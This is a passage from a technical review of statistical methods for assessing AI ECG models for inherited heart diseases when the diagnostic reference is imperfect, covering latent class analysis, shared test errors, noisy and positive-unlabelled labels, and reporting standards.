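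*p* · Se₁ · Se₂ + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

The other combinations have similar formulas.

Two tests in one population do not provide enough information to estimate the accuracy of both. They produce four combinations of results, but only three of the four shares can vary freely because they add up to 100%. There are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. In the 1,000-patient example, the four counts fit the true values, which are 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for the model and 90% and 85% for the criteria. They fit equally well if the criteria are perfect and the model has 74% sensitivity and 84% specificity, or if the model is perfect and the criteria have 79% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

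Hui and Walter's 1980 solution was to give both tests to a second population with a different prevalence. This adds three free numbers but only one unknown, so there are six of each. Suppose the second clinic has 100 cases per 1,000 patients. If the criteria were perfect, the model's sensitivity would have to be 74% in one clinic and 42% in the other. That is impossible if a test has the same accuracy everywhere, so the data rule out perfect criteria, and they rule out a perfect model in the same way.

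*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which uses this design, lists its assumptions: the prevalence differs between the populations, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors are independent. Equal accuracy is a doubtful assumption for inherited arrhythmias. Referred patients and relatives would be the obvious pair of populations, because the disease's prevalence differs between them. But the 1993 Schwartz score was far more sensitive in patients with suspicious findings than in relatives. In a Hui–Walter analysis, some of this difference would wrongly appear as a difference in prevalence or in the other test's accuracy.

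With three tests, one population is enough because the results provide seven free numbers for seven unknowns. Subtil and colleagues give a formula for the solution based on how much more often each pair of tests is positive together than chance would produce. If errors are independent, this excess is *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by the quality scores of the two tests, where a test's score is its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Multiplying the excess for tests 1 and 2 by the excess for tests 1 and 3, then dividing by the excess for tests 2 and 3, cancels the scores of tests 2 and 3, so test 1's is the only score left.

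### Two ECG tests that agree with each other

If two of the three tests use the same ECG, their agreement can outweigh the third test's results. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have ARVC, and 240 of those 400 have visible ECG changes. A neural network and a cardiologist both flag exactly those 240. MRI also detects 60% of the 400, but independently of the ECG, so it finds 144 of the 240 and 96 of the other 160. None of the tests gives false positives.

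| ECG network | Cardiologist reading the ECG | MRI | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | 144 |
| Positive | Positive | Negative | 96 |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | 96 |
| Negative | Negative | Negative | 664 |

Latent class analysis that assumes independent errors estimates that 240 patients have the disease, namely those with ECG changes. It estimates the sensitivity and specificity of both ECG tests at 100%, although their true sensitivity is 60%. It counts the 96 patients whom only MRI detected as false positives, and so estimates MRI's specificity at 87%. This solution reproduces all four counts exactly, so the data show no sign of a problem.

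Real tests' errors overlap less completely, but they bias the estimates in the same direction. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They analysed the data as if all the tests were independent. The estimated sensitivity of the two related tests was typically 9 percentage points too high, and about 40 points too high in the worst cases. The estimates of prevalence and of the other two tests' specificity tended to be too low.

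With four tests, researchers can check how well the solution fits, because the data provide 15 free numbers to estimate nine unknowns. The usual checks performed poorly in these simulations, detecting a problem in 65% to 74% of the datasets, depending on the method. The most popular check, a plot of the correlations that the model leaves unexplained, identified the pair that shared errors only 12% of the time and wrongly implicated the other two tests 65% of the time. This is probably because the analysis bases its definition of disease mainly on the two tests that agree most, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained. The checks worked better when the two independent tests were much more accurate than the related ones.

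*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes another check, repeating the analysis with different sets of three or more tests and comparing the results. Different results show that an assumption is false, but similar results do not prove that the errors are independent.

Researchers do better to decide in advance which tests are likely to share errors, based on how the tests work, and to include those shared errors in the analysis. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of four tests for a gut infection in sheep and goats, did this for two blood tests that measure the same biological process. An ARVC analysis would do the same for an ECG model and a cardiologist's ECG reading. Allowing for shared errors between two tests can add two unknowns, one for diseased patients and one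 for healthy ones. Four tests form six pairs, so there could be 12 extra unknowns, with only six spare numbers available to estimate them.

All the tests must also detect the same condition, an assumption that Cerullo, Sutton and colleagues (2022) state in *MetaBayesDTA*, a description of software for pooling accuracy studies. If researchers combine an ECG model with a gene test, which finds carriers, and MRI, which finds scar, the "diseased" group in the analysis may correspond to neither carriers nor people with visible disease.

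### Training on graded labels

The ARVC criteria grade a diagnosis as definite, borderline or possible, but training a network on yes-or-no labels requires putting each patient in one of two classes. Quansah and colleagues excluded borderline and indeterminate patients from training to avoid ambiguous labels.

Researchers could instead label each patient with a probability. The usual training loss still works, because if a patient's label is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the network's output is also 0.7. Borderline patients can then stay in the training data without counting as definite cases or controls.

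As with panel verdicts, using probabilities as labels only helps if they are realistic. In Bosman and colleagues' study, 86% of the patients who met the criteria had ARVC, compared with 2% of those who did not. But the second group includes borderline and possible patients as well as people with no findings, so the 2% does not show what label a borderline patient should get. A single value for each grade would also be crude, because "definite" covers patients with 4 points and patients with 7, and "possible" covers both healthy carriers and patients with two minor findings.

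Graded labels do not remove incorporation bias either. If inverted T waves moved a patient from a possible to a definite diagnosis, his label would have a higher probability because of his ECG, and the network would learn to give such ECGs a higher score.

### Allowing for wrong labels

When the rates of missed and false diagnoses are known, researchers can account for them during training. The network estimates the chance of disease, *q*, and the program converts it to the chance of receiving the label, which is 0.15 + 0.75*q* for the criteria in the 1,000-patient example. A patient with an 80% chance of ARVC should therefore receive the label 75% of the time. The program compares the converted chance with the actual label, so the network's output remains an estimate of the chance of disease.

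This fails if the error rates depend on the ECG, as they do for the 2010 criteria. If several doctors have labelled each patient, researchers can estimate each doctor's error rate. This is a latent class analysis with doctors in place of tests, and it can go wrong in the same way if the doctors all learned the disease from the same criteria.

Other methods look for labels that are probably wrong without knowing how many there are. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each helps select which examples the other ignores as probably mislabelled. *Stochastic co-teaching for training neural networks with unknown levels of label noise* tested a version of this on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ECGs from 18,885 patients. Its labels are general ECG findings, which the study grouped into five classes, rather than inherited arrhythmias. The method is particularly risky for a rare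 disease, because a correctly labelled patient with an unusual form of ARVC may look just like a mislabelled one, and the networks may then ignore examples that the training set already has too few of.

Research on inherited arrhythmias has so far focused on the shortage of labels. In *AI-ECG classification for Brugada syndrome*, Saleh, Hadadi and colleagues (2026) studied another inherited disease that can cause sudden death and has a characteristic ECG pattern. They trained a network on a quarter of 704 ECGs and tested it on the rest, where its AUROC was 0.962. Pretraining it on 19,472 other ECGs, either normal or showing right bundle branch block, raised the AUROC by 0.019.

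None of that corrects wrong labels. However, an expert checked every ECG in the study's main dataset for the Brugada pattern, so the label describes the recording and not just the patient, which matters because the pattern comes and goes. The team also used 717 recordings from 67 patients with confirmed Brugada syndrome, without labels, to teach a network what ECGs look like in general. Only some of these recordings showed the pattern. The gains from such training were smaller and less consistent.

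### Treating controls as unconfirmed

Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that the diagnosed cases are correct and that everyone else may or may not have the disease. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the method, gives diabetes as an example, since many people with diabetes are undiagnosed. The approach suits LQTS when the cases are carriers of a pathogenic variant and the controls never had a gene test. It suits ARVC less well if the cases are patients who met the 2010 criteria, because some of those diagnoses are wrong.

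The simplest form of the method assumes that every true case has the same chance of being diagnosed, whatever the ECG looks like. If that chance is 20%, a network trained to recognise diagnosed people will give a score of 0.2 × *q*, where *q* is the probability of being a true case, and dividing by 0.2 recovers *q*. This assumption can fail with the 1993 Schwartz score, which identified about 20% of the carriers among the relatives studied by Hofman and colleagues. A relative with a QTc of 490 milliseconds always reaches the threshold of 4 points, so a well-trained network would give him a score close to 1. Dividing that by 0.2 would put his probability of being a carrier at about 500%, which is impossible.

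*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes a method that lets the chance of diagnosis depend on some of a person's characteristics. For LQTS, these could include QTc, symptoms and whether a relative has the disease. The method estimates how likely each undiagnosed person is to be a case, uses these estimates to update both the disease model and the chance of diagnosis, and repeats. In the paper's experiments, it worked better than the leading methods that assume the same chance of diagnosis for everyone.

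Missed diagnoses are difficult to correct for in ECG models because the same ECG features are linked to both having the disease and being diagnosed with it. Suppose 21% of people with a certain ECG pattern have a diagnosis of ACM. Perhaps 21% have the disease and doctors found every case, or perhaps 70% have it and doctors found 30% of those cases. The labels would be the same either way. To tell which is true, researchers would need outside information, such as gene tests or contrast MRI scans in a random sample of the undiagnosed people.

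*An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (2024) applies the idea at large scale to ordinary ECG findings. Doctors often list only some of the findings on an ECG, so the team did not assume that an unlisted finding was absent. They corrected for missing labels by adjusting the weights of positive and negative labels in the training loss.

The method would change little for ARVC models with ordinary hospital controls, such as that of Haq and colleagues, because hardly any of the controls have undiagnosed disease. It could help more in family clinics, where many people without a diagnosis are carriers.

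### What to report

Even without these methods, researchers can show how much a result depends on the reference. For ARVC, they could report a model's accuracy against the full criteria, the criteria without the ECG items, and a panel that did not see the ECG. Agreement with references that make different kinds of errors is stronger evidence than a high score against one of them. Researchers should choose the main reference before the analysis so that they cannot select the most flattering result afterwards.

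Researchers can also recalculate a test's accuracy for a range of plausible errors in the reference. The table does this for the simplest ECG test for ARVC, an inverted T wave in V3. It uses the Johns Hopkins counts from Quansah and colleagues, in which 248 of 329 patients with ARVC and 40 of 359 without it had the inversion. The ranges come from Obradović's formulas. The last column assumes that the test and the criteria tend to misclassify the same patients, which is likely because the criteria include inverted T waves.

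| Assumed sensitivity / specificity of the 2010 criteria | T wave's sensitivity / specificity, no assumption about shared errors | If the errors tend to be shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 75% / 89% | 75% / 89% |
| 95% / 99% | 71–77% / 87–93% | 71–74% / 87–90% |
| 89% / 97% | 66–80% / 85–100% | 66–73% / 85–92% |
| 85% / 97% | 63–77% / 84–100% | 63–72% / 84–95% |
| 89% / 90% | 64–86% / 79–99% | 64–75% / 79–89% |

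With shared errors, the true sensitivity is no higher than the published 75% in any row, and it could be as low as 63%. Lowering the specificity of the criteria from 97% to 90% widens the range for the T wave's sensitivity from 14 to 22 percentage points if nothing is assumed about shared errors. The ranges would be wider still if they included the uncertainty from having only 688 patients.

Current guidance does not require an analysis that allows for errors in the reference standard. Under the STARD 2015 checklist, which STARD-AI extends to AI models, authors should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and, if there were alternatives, explain why they chose it. They should also report whether the people who applied it knew the result of the test under evaluation, and how they handled missing and indeterminate results. The 2015 checklist has no separate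 item for how often the reference standard is wrong, so authors would have to discuss this among the study's limitations.

The FDA's guidance requires confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity, but according to Obradović it neither requires nor suggests a correction for an imperfect reference. A confidence interval reflects only chance variation between samples, so a very large study could report a narrow interval around the wrong value.

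If authors publish the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at the chosen threshold, others can correct the results later. Obradović reanalysed the BinaxNOW study from its published counts, without access to patient records. An AUROC alone does not allow this kind of reanalysis.
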